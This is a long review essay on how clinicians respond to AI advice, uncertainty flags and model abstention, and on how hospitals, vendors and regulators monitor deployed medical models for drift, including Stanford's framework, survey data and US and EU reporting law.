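Clinicians can also make mistakes by ignoring correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports dermatologists' answers before and after they saw an AI's advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they took the advice only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time (487 of 569). They therefore gave up a right answer in 82 cases but ignored correct advice in 1,245. A good display would need to persuade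 these doctors to accept correct advice as well as warn them about wrong advice.

### How flags can lower accuracy

Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 15 wrong. Clinicians catch 5 of the errors and accept all 85 correct outputs, so 90 final decisions are correct. The hospital then adds a flag for uncertain outputs, and the flag marks 9 of the 15 errors.

| | No flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
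| Right outputs accepted | 85 of 85 | 83 of 85 |
| Flagged errors corrected | | 6 of 9 |
| Unflagged errors corrected | | 0 of 6 |
| All errors corrected | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Right final decisions | 90 | 89 |

Clinicians now correct one more error, but they also overturn two right outputs, so the total falls to 89. They have stopped catching the six unflagged errors because they take the missing flag as reassurance. If they had checked unflagged outputs as carefully as before, they would have corrected about two of the six, and the total would have been 91.

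The flags could still be worth having. They reduce the model's uncorrected errors from 10 to 9 but lead clinicians to overturn two more correct outputs, so they reduce overall harm if an uncorrected error is more than twice as harmful as overturning a correct output. That is probably true for a scan where the error is a missed bleed and the overturned output leads to an unnecessary second scan.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this kind of reassurance "AI Omission Trust", the tendency to treat a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They argue that it gets worse as clinicians trust a system more, and that incident reports won't reveal it because they will record only that the clinician missed something. The idea is plausible, but they derived it from the literature and have not tested it.

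### Thirty pharmacists and 200 pill bottles each

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials that compare the same AI advice with and without an uncertainty display. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with a reference image and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. When using AI, half the pharmacists saw tick boxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half saw the tick boxes and a histogram of 50 probabilities the model generated by Monte Carlo dropout, where a wide spread meant an uncertain identification.

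The table shows the share of correct decisions. The figures without AI cover all bottles with the right pill or all bottles with the wrong one, since there was no advice.

| Bottle | AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill | Accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill | Reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
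| Wrong pill | Reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill | Accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists did best overall without the histogram. The histogram improved their decisions in three of the four situations, but it made them reject more correct pills in the most common one.

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects against advice to approve a wrong pill, but they base this on only two bottles per pharmacist. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 of 30 decisions, a difference of two. The stronger evidence comes from the wrong pills that the AI correctly rejected, where the histogram group made about 14 more correct decisions out of 330.

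The researchers suggest that the histogram raised doubts and made pharmacists more cautious. But caution alone can't explain why the histogram group accepted more of the correct pills the AI recommended rejecting. The histogram probably also helped some pharmacists recognise weak advice.

The trial included far more errors than a pharmacy would see. About a quarter of the bottles held the wrong pill, and the researchers lowered the model's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, if the AI's advice were nearly always right and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, the histogram would help them catch about two more wrong pills in every 3,000 prescriptions and lead them to reject about 150 more right ones. A pharmacy might accept the extra rejections, since a recheck is quick and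 the wrong drug can kill. But pharmacists who saw so few real errors might become less cautious.

### What clinicians do when the model abstains

A model can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, an option that appeals to some doctors. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Simulations usually assume that when the model withholds an output, clinicians decide as they would without AI.

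*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure in an online survey. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination or none, and the clinician decided on a treatment for each condition. Each clinician handled three cases alone, then six with AI. Half of the AI cases had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as harmful. One randomised group saw those predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

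| Conditions with a prediction marked as harmful | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding these predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments, which were about as common when the model abstained as when it gave wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues consider this important because undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

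Although the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", some may still have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. The model also kept showing its predictions for the other conditions, which may have made those come to mind more easily. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, the AI withheld its whole output, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong advice.

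The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the model abstained on all of its errors and few of its correct predictions. A real system has to estimate its own uncertainty and would miss some errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites findings that medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. The 55% is therefore probably optimistic for this kind of abstention. The comparison with no AI is also weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because the cases without AI always came first. The overall difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, though the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

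### More trust in outlines of spinal tuberculosis

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, but on a different measure. The model outlines infected areas of the spine on MRI and can add a heatmap showing where the outline is uncertain. Nine physicians each assessed 30 cases, half with the heatmap and half without. With the heatmap, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

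The study did not measure whether physicians accepted the good outlines and rejected the bad ones. The researchers chose ten cases with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. An ideal heatmap would have raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones, but the article reports only average trust across the cases. The shorter review time is also ambiguous, since physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful areas or may have checked less.

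Physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher when they saw the heatmap (3.7 against 3.4), although the same model had drawn them, which suggests that the display made the model look better. The heatmap marked the incorrect area of the outline in four of five obvious failures, but the study did not test whether physicians then corrected those outlines. It also had no group that worked without AI.

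Other studies found similar gaps between perception and performance. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), an AI system that let nephrology and obstetrics clinicians inspect the data behind its predictions made them significantly more confident, but did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate. Participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) rated an AI as more accurate after seeing its confidence levels.

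### Earlier experiments with explanations and answer sets

Before testing abstention with clinicians, researchers tested whether explanations would help them notice a faulty model. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians diagnose cases of respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations could have revealed the bias, but most clinicians did not use them to detect it.

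Prinster, one of the researchers behind WATCH, published an experiment with other colleagues in *Radiology* in 2024. They gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, some of it wrong, and varied the AI's stated confidence. One group saw the suspicious area marked on the X-ray, while the other saw a similar image from an earlier patient. Marking the area led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right, but it made physicians quicker to side with the AI whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians did not rate either explanation as significantly more useful, so asking their preference would not have revealed the effect.

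Researchers have tested conformal answer sets mainly on lay people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets, which get longer when the model is less certain, with sets of a fixed length. Both kinds contained the true answer equally often, so any difference had to come from what people learned from the varying length. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. In another 2024 experiment, Zhang, Hullman and colleagues asked people to label photographs. For easy images, conformal sets were no better than the model's single best answer and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short. This is promising for drift, but labeling photographs of everyday objects is weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a set.

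*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic problem: nobody has defined the best way to use a set. If a doctor knows there is a 55% chance that a brain scan shows a bleed, she can weigh that risk against the harm of treating unnecessarily. If she sees only "bleed or calcification", she knows that such sets contain the true answer for 90% of patients, but not how likely a bleed is. Two sensible doctors could therefore make different decisions from the same set. A doctor may also have information the model lacks, such as a recent fall, and the method gives no rule for when to choose an answer outside the set.

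### What radiologists say they want

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. All the radiologists had used AI for chest X-rays for four years and used it every day. They most wanted a heatmap of suspicious areas and a confidence level for each finding, although one said she paid little attention to confidence. They also asked how the software calculated its scores, how accurate it was overall, and which findings it often got wrong.

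Participants wanted very little of this information on the screen at once. Several preferred to read the original X-ray before switching the heatmap on, and wanted each marked area to name the finding it referred to. For diagnoses that depend on a patient's history, such as tuberculosis, one participant suggested that the software either hide an ambiguous result or mark it clearly as uncertain.

One radiologist said, "I trust it more when it shows confidence levels", but more trust helps only if the confidence levels are accurate. An AI expert warned that the heatmap can mark the wrong place even when the score for a finding is high.

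One good reason for the switch is that it lets the radiologist form her own opinion before she sees the AI's. But in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who could ask for the AI's advice made no better decisions overall than people who always saw it. When they asked, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they missed some good advice as well as some bad. Radiologists may behave differently, because they can recognise more of the AI's mistakes than an untrained person judging faces can.

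### Possible reasons for the mixed results

Over-reliance, the usual explanation when clinicians accept wrong AI outputs, is easy to overestimate because clinicians would make some of the same errors without seeing the output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the suggestion was generated but hidden. The 17-point difference is a better measure of over-reliance than the 57%, and it was not statistically significant. A study of unflagged errors also needs a comparison with hidden outputs, because flags may miss the same errors that clinicians would make on their own.

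With warning fatigue, clinicians would make the opposite mistake and ignore correct flags. The pharmacists spent about an hour on the study and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey about 20 minutes, so neither study could measure the effect of months of warnings. Fatigue may also be worse with a more accurate model. Suppose a display flags 60% of a model's errors and 10% of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, the display flags 9 errors and about 8 correct outputs, so about half of the flags are justified. If the model is wrong in only 2 of 100, the display flags about one error and ten correct outputs, so only 11% of the flags are justified. Experiments that add errors to get quicker results therefore make the flags look more useful than they would be on a ward.

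Clinicians' experience seems to matter, though it is unclear what kind. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software, but by only 2 points among those who had. Those who had used it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors. In the spinal tuberculosis study, the heatmap raised trust most among residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, which could help if they had been too sceptical but could otherwise be dangerous. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* found that physicians who had used AI before were more confident in their decisions, but that extra information about the AI had no significant effect on confidence. Training may help, but *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that overconfident AI output lowers clinicians' accuracy even after training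 in AI.

The wording and form of the display could also explain some failures. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret uncertainty displays and may ignore them. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, people unfamiliar with statistics found the pill histogram hard to understand. Counts may be easier to understand than percentages. In a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 physicians interpreted positive test results correctly 10% of the time when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts of patients. A display could use counts too, such as "of 100 similar scans, 30 showed a bleed", but the experiment didn't test AI advice.

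Both vague and detailed expressions of uncertainty can change how people use AI answers without improving their judgement. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged language made people accept fewer AI answers without making their judgements more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words of a language model's answer made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between facts in the answer made people follow fewer links and search the web less, as if they no longer needed to check the answer themselves.

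Designers can combine a quick category with a detailed display. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends a short summary with the details available underneath. This fits what the radiologists asked for, but no experiment described here tested whether clinicians are better at accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones with this layered display than with a plain percentage.

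### When to show an uncertain output and when to withhold it

The case for showing an uncertain output is that even a weak prediction contains information. A 30% risk of a bleed may be enough to order another scan, even though the prediction is far from certain. A doctor who isn't shown the prediction might assume the risk is low. In the pharmacists' trial, the display also helped with the more dangerous kind of mistake, dispensing the wrong pill. Reliable high-confidence ratings might give clinicians who ignore most correct advice, as the dermatologists did, a reason to accept more of it.

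The argument for withholding an uncertain prediction is that people find it hard to disregard advice once they have seen it. In the *JAMA* study, explanations barely reduced the harm from biased predictions, and there is little reason to expect a displayed uncertainty percentage to do better. In the abstention study, hiding wrong predictions prevented unnecessary treatments. A hospital should therefore consider abstention mainly where overtreatment is the greater danger, or where another reader will examine the case anyway.

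An abstention message should make clear that the condition is still possible. A message such as "The model could not assess pneumonia, so please check for it" might prevent some of the missed treatments that followed "the model defers to you", but nobody seems to have tested this. Showing no message when the result is uncertain is riskier, at least for software that normally alerts on dangerous findings, because the clinician can't tell "no bleed found" from "not sure".

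Abstention might also affect how clinicians respond to the model's later advice. They could trust its answers more because it withholds uncertain ones, or lose interest in it because it often gives no answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that better advice helps only if users are still willing to take it, and that research on abstention has focused mostly on when a model should abstain.

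### A trial that could settle the question

A trial to decide between these options needs four groups: clinicians without AI, clinicians who see only the model's output, clinicians who see the output with an uncertainty display, and clinicians using a model that abstains when uncertain. The software should calculate the same flags for every case in all four groups, even when it doesn't show them. Researchers could then compare how often clinicians decide correctly on cases with correct outputs, flagged errors and unflagged errors. The flags would have to come from the model's real uncertainty estimate, not from the known diagnoses.

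Researchers testing an uncertainty display should randomize clinicians or whole reading sessions, because a radiologist used to seeing flags may check the next scan less carefully if it has none. They should also decide in advance how harmful each kind of mistake is relative to the others. Otherwise, supporters of the display could cite the extra model errors clinicians caught, and opponents could cite the correct outputs clinicians overturned.

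The size of the trial will depend on how often the model makes errors that the flags miss. Suppose clinicians normally catch a third of these errors, and reassurance from seeing no flag cuts that to 15%. Each group would need about 85 such errors to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop with a standard test at the 5% significance level. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the flags miss 40% of its errors, 2% of cases contain an error that the flags miss. Each group would then need about 4,250 readings, and somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

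A laboratory study could reach that number sooner by including more errors, but clinicians would soon learn to be suspicious. It probably makes sense to start with a laboratory study to choose the wording and discard bad designs, then run a trial in ordinary practice for long enough that warning fatigue can appear. Both should include patients seen after a known change, such as a new scanner. A display that helps with familiar patients could harm new ones if it still shows high confidence when the model is wrong.

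## Who should monitor, and what should follow an alert?

When nurses at the University of Michigan complained about sepsis alerts in April 2020, someone at the hospital had the authority to pause them. At other hospitals, it may be unclear who has that authority. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual AI tools. The white paper draws on discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators.

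A hospital could monitor its own models or leave the job to the vendor, an independent body or the regulator. Each has different information and a reason to keep quiet about a bad result.

| Monitor | What it can see | What it lacks | What it could gain by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its patients, their outcomes, and changes in its laboratory, scanners and treatments | Enough patients to judge small groups; the model's internals; often staff | Fewer lawsuits, and less embarrassment for whoever chose the tool |
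| Vendor | Every version of the model, and many customers' results if they share them | Most outcomes, and local causes of drift | Sales and renewals |
| Independent body | Results from many hospitals side by side | Data that members don't send; power to stop a model | Continued fees and cooperation from members |
| Regulator | Reports from the whole country, and manufacturers' confidential files | How often hospitals use each device; tools outside its remit | Less criticism for having cleared the device |

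The last column describes incentives and isn't evidence that anyone has hidden a failure.

Hospital staff can find out about a new laboratory analyser the same day, and they can stop alerts from reaching a ward. But one hospital may have too few patients to detect a decline. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 3,300 hospitalisations. A hospital with 10,000 hospitalisations a year would need four months, while 40 such hospitals together would need three days, plus the wait for outcomes.

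A vendor with 40 customers could do that count if the customers sent it their outcomes. But a pooled figure can hide a decline at one hospital, so the vendor would also have to check each hospital separately, with the same small numbers. In a policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't monitor the models alone, and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. A vendor with several products would designate one core system to enforce safety standards across all of them. The brief also suggests that an independent body may have to oversee the monitoring, because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work.

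It seems better to divide the work than to choose one monitor. The hospital has to keep the power to stop a model, because it is treating the patients. The vendor should announce every version change and provide the scores behind the model's yes-or-no answers. An outside body can compare hospitals, and a regulator can compel a vendor to cooperate. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing the duties explicitly in purchasing and governance agreements. That makes sense, since a hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. Joyce and colleagues add that even for a purchased tool, the hospital needs its own technology owner, a named person who understands how the tool works.

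### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care now uses for both predictive models and generative AI. Its starting principle is that staff must take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended. The framework covers system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity concerns whether the software runs without errors and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it. Performance concerns whether its output stays accurate as medical practice and the data change, and impact concerns whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

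For each of these, a monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and what they should do. A plan for the hypothetical sepsis model might look like this:

| | Metric | Review | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of eligible patients who get a score | Every hour | Data engineer | Below 95%: repair the data feed and tell the wards that scores are missing |
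| Performance | Sensitivity, and observed ÷ predicted cases | Every month | Data scientist | Outside the limits: find the cause, then correct, revert or pause |
| Impact | Share of alerts that staff act on, and time to treatment | Every quarter | Senior ward doctor | No benefit for two quarters: change how staff respond, or retire the model |

A model can pass two of these checks and fail the third if it runs without errors and predicts sepsis well but nurses ignore its alerts. The impact figures also help the data scientist interpret the performance figures, because an apparent rise in precision may only mean that nurses have stopped responding.

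Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with limited resources. They also found it hard to fit monitoring into a complex organisation where priorities and definitions of success conflict. For example, an infection specialist may want the sepsis model to miss fewer cases, while a head nurse wants fewer false alerts. Unless they agree on limits before launch, one could defend the model and the other demand its withdrawal based on the same monthly figures.

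Stanford has unusual advantages. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), its chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, says that top executives sit on the AI committees instead of delegating the work. Stanford also has a chief data scientist and a medical school whose data science team designed its assessment method. Stanford's experience is good evidence that a wealthy academic hospital can run such a system, but weak evidence that a small rural one can.

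### One alert, from signal to notice

The provenance panel for the woman on the maternity ward showed an open drift alert because white-cell counts had shifted after the laboratory changed its analyser. Suppose the alert reaches the model's technology owner on Monday morning. She first checks that no data are missing, then compares the date of the shift with the hospital's record of equipment changes. The laboratory installed the new analyser on Friday, and it gives counts about 10% higher than the old one for the same blood.

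Next she measures the effect, much as Clalit did for its new blood-test kit. She runs the model twice on the 1,000 patients it has scored since Friday. It flags 140 patients with the new counts and 110 with the counts converted to the old scale, so the analyser has added about 30 flags.

What she does next depends on limits that the hospital should have set in advance. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends defining warning and stop thresholds. Crossing one can lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, when patients' safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. The right repair depends on the cause:

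| What she finds | Action |
|---|---|
| One input has changed scale | Convert the input and keep the model |
| Sepsis is rarer, but the ranking of patients is still good | Recalibrate |
| The vendor's latest update made the model worse | Revert to the previous version |
| The cause is unknown and patients may be at risk | Pause the model and use a substitute |
| The model works but no longer helps anyone | Retire it |

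Here she should convert the counts. Recalibrating the model by lowering every score might return the total number of flags to normal, but patients without a recent white-cell count, whose scores were right, would then get scores that are too low. Reverting to version 3.1 wouldn't help either, because it would use the same inflated counts. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as one option after staff have found the cause, not as an automatic response to every shift.

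Pausing a model can also harm patients. Suppose its alerts normally prevent ten deteriorations a week, and a fault cuts that to five. Pausing it for a week would lead to five deteriorations that the faulty model would have prevented. Pausing can still be right if the wrong alerts do more harm than that, for instance by prompting dangerous treatment. Joyce and colleagues recommend planning a substitute workflow before launch, so that care can continue when a tool goes offline. For sepsis, nurses could calculate a standard score by hand.

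Someone must also have the authority to act at any hour. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the software immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to use again. A bedside doctor can make the first, and the senior clinician on duty could make the second. Someone who didn't install the model should probably make the third, since those who did may be eager to see it running again. This fits Joyce and colleagues' advice to keep the team that oversees a tool separate from the team that deploys it, if the hospital has enough people.

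Once she has tested the conversion, the clinicians need a notice such as this one:

> From Friday to Tuesday at 14:00, the sepsis score was too high for some patients because the laboratory's new analyser gives higher white-cell counts. We have corrected it. Please review any patient who is on antibiotics mainly because of this score. We can answer questions on extension 4410.

Doctors learn from the notice whether the score was too high or too low and which patients to check. If the score had been too low, a general notice wouldn't be enough, because doctors couldn't tell which patients should have had an alert. The hospital would have to recalculate the scores and contact the doctors of every patient whose corrected score was above the threshold. It could do that only if it had kept the model's inputs and outputs, as MedLog proposes.

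### How many hospitals could do this

Official survey figures look encouraging. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals said they used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know, which is high given that each hospital was supposed to give the survey to the person who knew most about its health IT.

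Hospitals answering the survey decided for themselves what counted as monitoring. Most institutions in the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that his hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, so it started by checking each model at least once a year. A hospital that did only this could truthfully have answered yes to the survey, but it might not have noticed the analyser for 11 months.

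Responsibility also looks clearer in the survey than it may be in practice. Chang and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Hospitals named a dedicated committee most often (66%) and IT staff least often (41%). Several groups can check each other's work, but the survey answers don't make clear who would deal with an alert. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a clearer arrangement, in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. It also warns that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

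Poorer hospitals are the least likely to have those three people. In the survey, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own patients. About half of hospitals answered the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this, but hospitals that neglect monitoring may have been less willing to reply.

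Large health systems have difficulty monitoring AI because they use so many tools. In TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia reports about 70 AI features in use and at least 12 more every month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI use cases. Its assurance lab tests the riskier tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. This work can require staff to map how people use each tool, design and run tests, and set up monitoring.

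In an older example reported by Scientific American, Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability, or nearly 58 hours each. At that rate, auditing 12 new features a month would take about 690 hours a month, roughly the work of four full-time employees, not including monitoring the old ones. Many of Inova's features probably don't need such a thorough audit. But *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that if hospitals treat monitoring as general IT overhead, they may not notice that it is taking staff away from other services.

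Inova and the company Signal 1 have tried to reduce the work with a standard set of measures for each type of tool. Inova's chief data and AI officer estimates that these cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs, so staff add only the rest. Inova helped develop the platform, so an independent check of that figure would be useful. Mount Sinai is testing whether the platform can match its existing process with less staff time.

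The survey of predictive AI also covers a shrinking share of the AI tools hospitals use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which uses a 2025 survey, reports that more hospitals now use tools that generate text or other content than tools that make predictions. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees review new AI products but not the AI features that vendors switch on inside existing business software. A hospital can't monitor a model it doesn't know it has, so Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory that names an accountable person for every tool.

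### Why adverse-event reports miss a slow decline

If hospitals can't monitor every model, regulators can't rely on the number of harm reports alone to tell whether models are failing. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices in the FDA's database, little more than one per device. This could mean that the devices are very safe or that people rarely report their failures. The count alone can't settle which, because it doesn't include how often hospitals used each device.

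A gradual decline is especially unlikely to produce reports. Suppose a hospital treats 330 patients with sepsis a year. At a sensitivity of 80%, its model misses 66 of them. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses 99, but nobody can tell which 33 were missed because of the decline. Each missed case looks like the 66 that everyone expected, so no doctor has a clear malfunction to report. Miscalibration is even harder to notice in one patient, because a predicted risk of 30% can be wrong whether or not she becomes ill.

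Joyce and colleagues add that patients and their families often detect ordinary medical errors, but usually don't know that AI played a part in their care. Clinicians may not know either, or may attribute the error to a colleague. Duke Health therefore added an AI flag to its existing safety-report form. When a report carries the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the investigation. This should improve the reports people make, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody recognises.

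### What American and European law require

American reporting rules are designed around identifiable events. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

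A device that no longer performs as claimed on its label has malfunctioned in the legal sense, so a large fall in sensitivity could count as a malfunction, but someone would first have to measure it. The FDA can order follow-up studies of particular devices, but no general rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring an AI model's accuracy in use. According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*, they also don't have to update a model whose performance has declined. Many documentation and administrative tools are outside the FDA's authority.

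The European Medical Devices Regulation already gives manufacturers a broader duty. They must actively collect and analyse data on a device for as long as it is in use, and report both serious incidents and any statistically significant increase in less serious ones that could change the balance of benefits and risks. The rule on trends suits drift better than a rule about single injuries, but it still depends on people recognising the incidents.

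The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to monitor its performance throughout its life (Article 72). Organisations that use the system will have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they find a serious risk (Article 26). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that this monitoring should include input drift, calibration, missed and late diagnoses, and how often doctors overrule the model.

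Those duties won't apply for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that wants more than the device regulation provides has to ask for it in its contracts.

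### Registries, a contract and a federal programme

Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, argues that review before release is insufficient because some AI devices behave unpredictably only after deployment. It proposes regularly retesting the riskier devices on existing test data and pooling hospitals' results in registries. Retesting would detect a vendor's unannounced change to the software, but detecting a change in patients would require the registries.

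The American College of Radiology already runs a shared monitoring service. According to Joyce and colleagues, it automatically collects outcome data on certain types of AI tool from participating organisations, sends each one its own results and looks for trends that no single organisation could detect. If one radiology department's results worsen while the others stay level, the cause is probably local. If they all worsen in the same week, the obvious cause to suspect is the vendor's latest update. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* has tested the feasibility of such a service in computer simulations.

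The FDA may soon get better information too. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. Health Data Management reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, and the details of the contract come only from his remarks. He also said that ECRI's network for reporting device problems now covers AI and has begun to receive reports. The network will have the usual weakness of voluntary reports, so the contract could matter more if it leads hospitals to measure performance in the same way.

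PRECISE-AI is more ambitious. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, wants software that detects a decline in a clinical model and corrects it. The programme has five technical areas:

| Area | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Extract data automatically from different sources to establish the truth about each patient |
| 2 | Monitor performance continuously, find the cause of a decline, and suggest or make corrections |
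| 3 | Measure uncertainty and find better ways to communicate it to clinicians and developers |
| 4 | Share data between medical institutions and research teams |
| 5 | Independently verify the progress of the other four |

The first area may be the most valuable, since slow and missing labels limit almost every monitoring method. The second is more controversial because ARPA-H wants some corrections to happen without human oversight. Automatic correction would be reasonable for a fault that software can identify with certainty, such as a laboratory switching units, but dangerous for a sepsis model whose alerts prevent the outcomes it predicts. The software could mistake the prevented cases for false alarms and wrongly adjust the model.

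ARPA-H justifies the programme by claiming that no current clinical AI model is regularly tested during use. The claim is too strong, given the monitoring at Stanford and Mount Sinai, but regular testing seems uncommon. The call for proposals has closed, and the programme's page lists no awards or results.

### Accreditation by radiologists

Fang and colleagues propose that a professional body should make monitoring a condition of accreditation. The American College of Radiology already accredits imaging facilities, with radiologists judging whether each facility meets professional standards, and it has begun to develop an accreditation process for AI. Fang and colleagues want that process to include real-time monitoring, and suggest that other professional groups could do the same in their fields. Radiology is a sensible place to start because it accounts for about 76% of the AI devices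 that the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

An accreditor that visits every few years can't detect drift itself, but it can ask for last month's figures, who reviewed them and what happened after the last alert. A hospital that has to answer those questions has a reason to keep monitoring. The accreditor has little to gain from protecting a particular vendor, although it may not want to lose the facilities that pay for accreditation.

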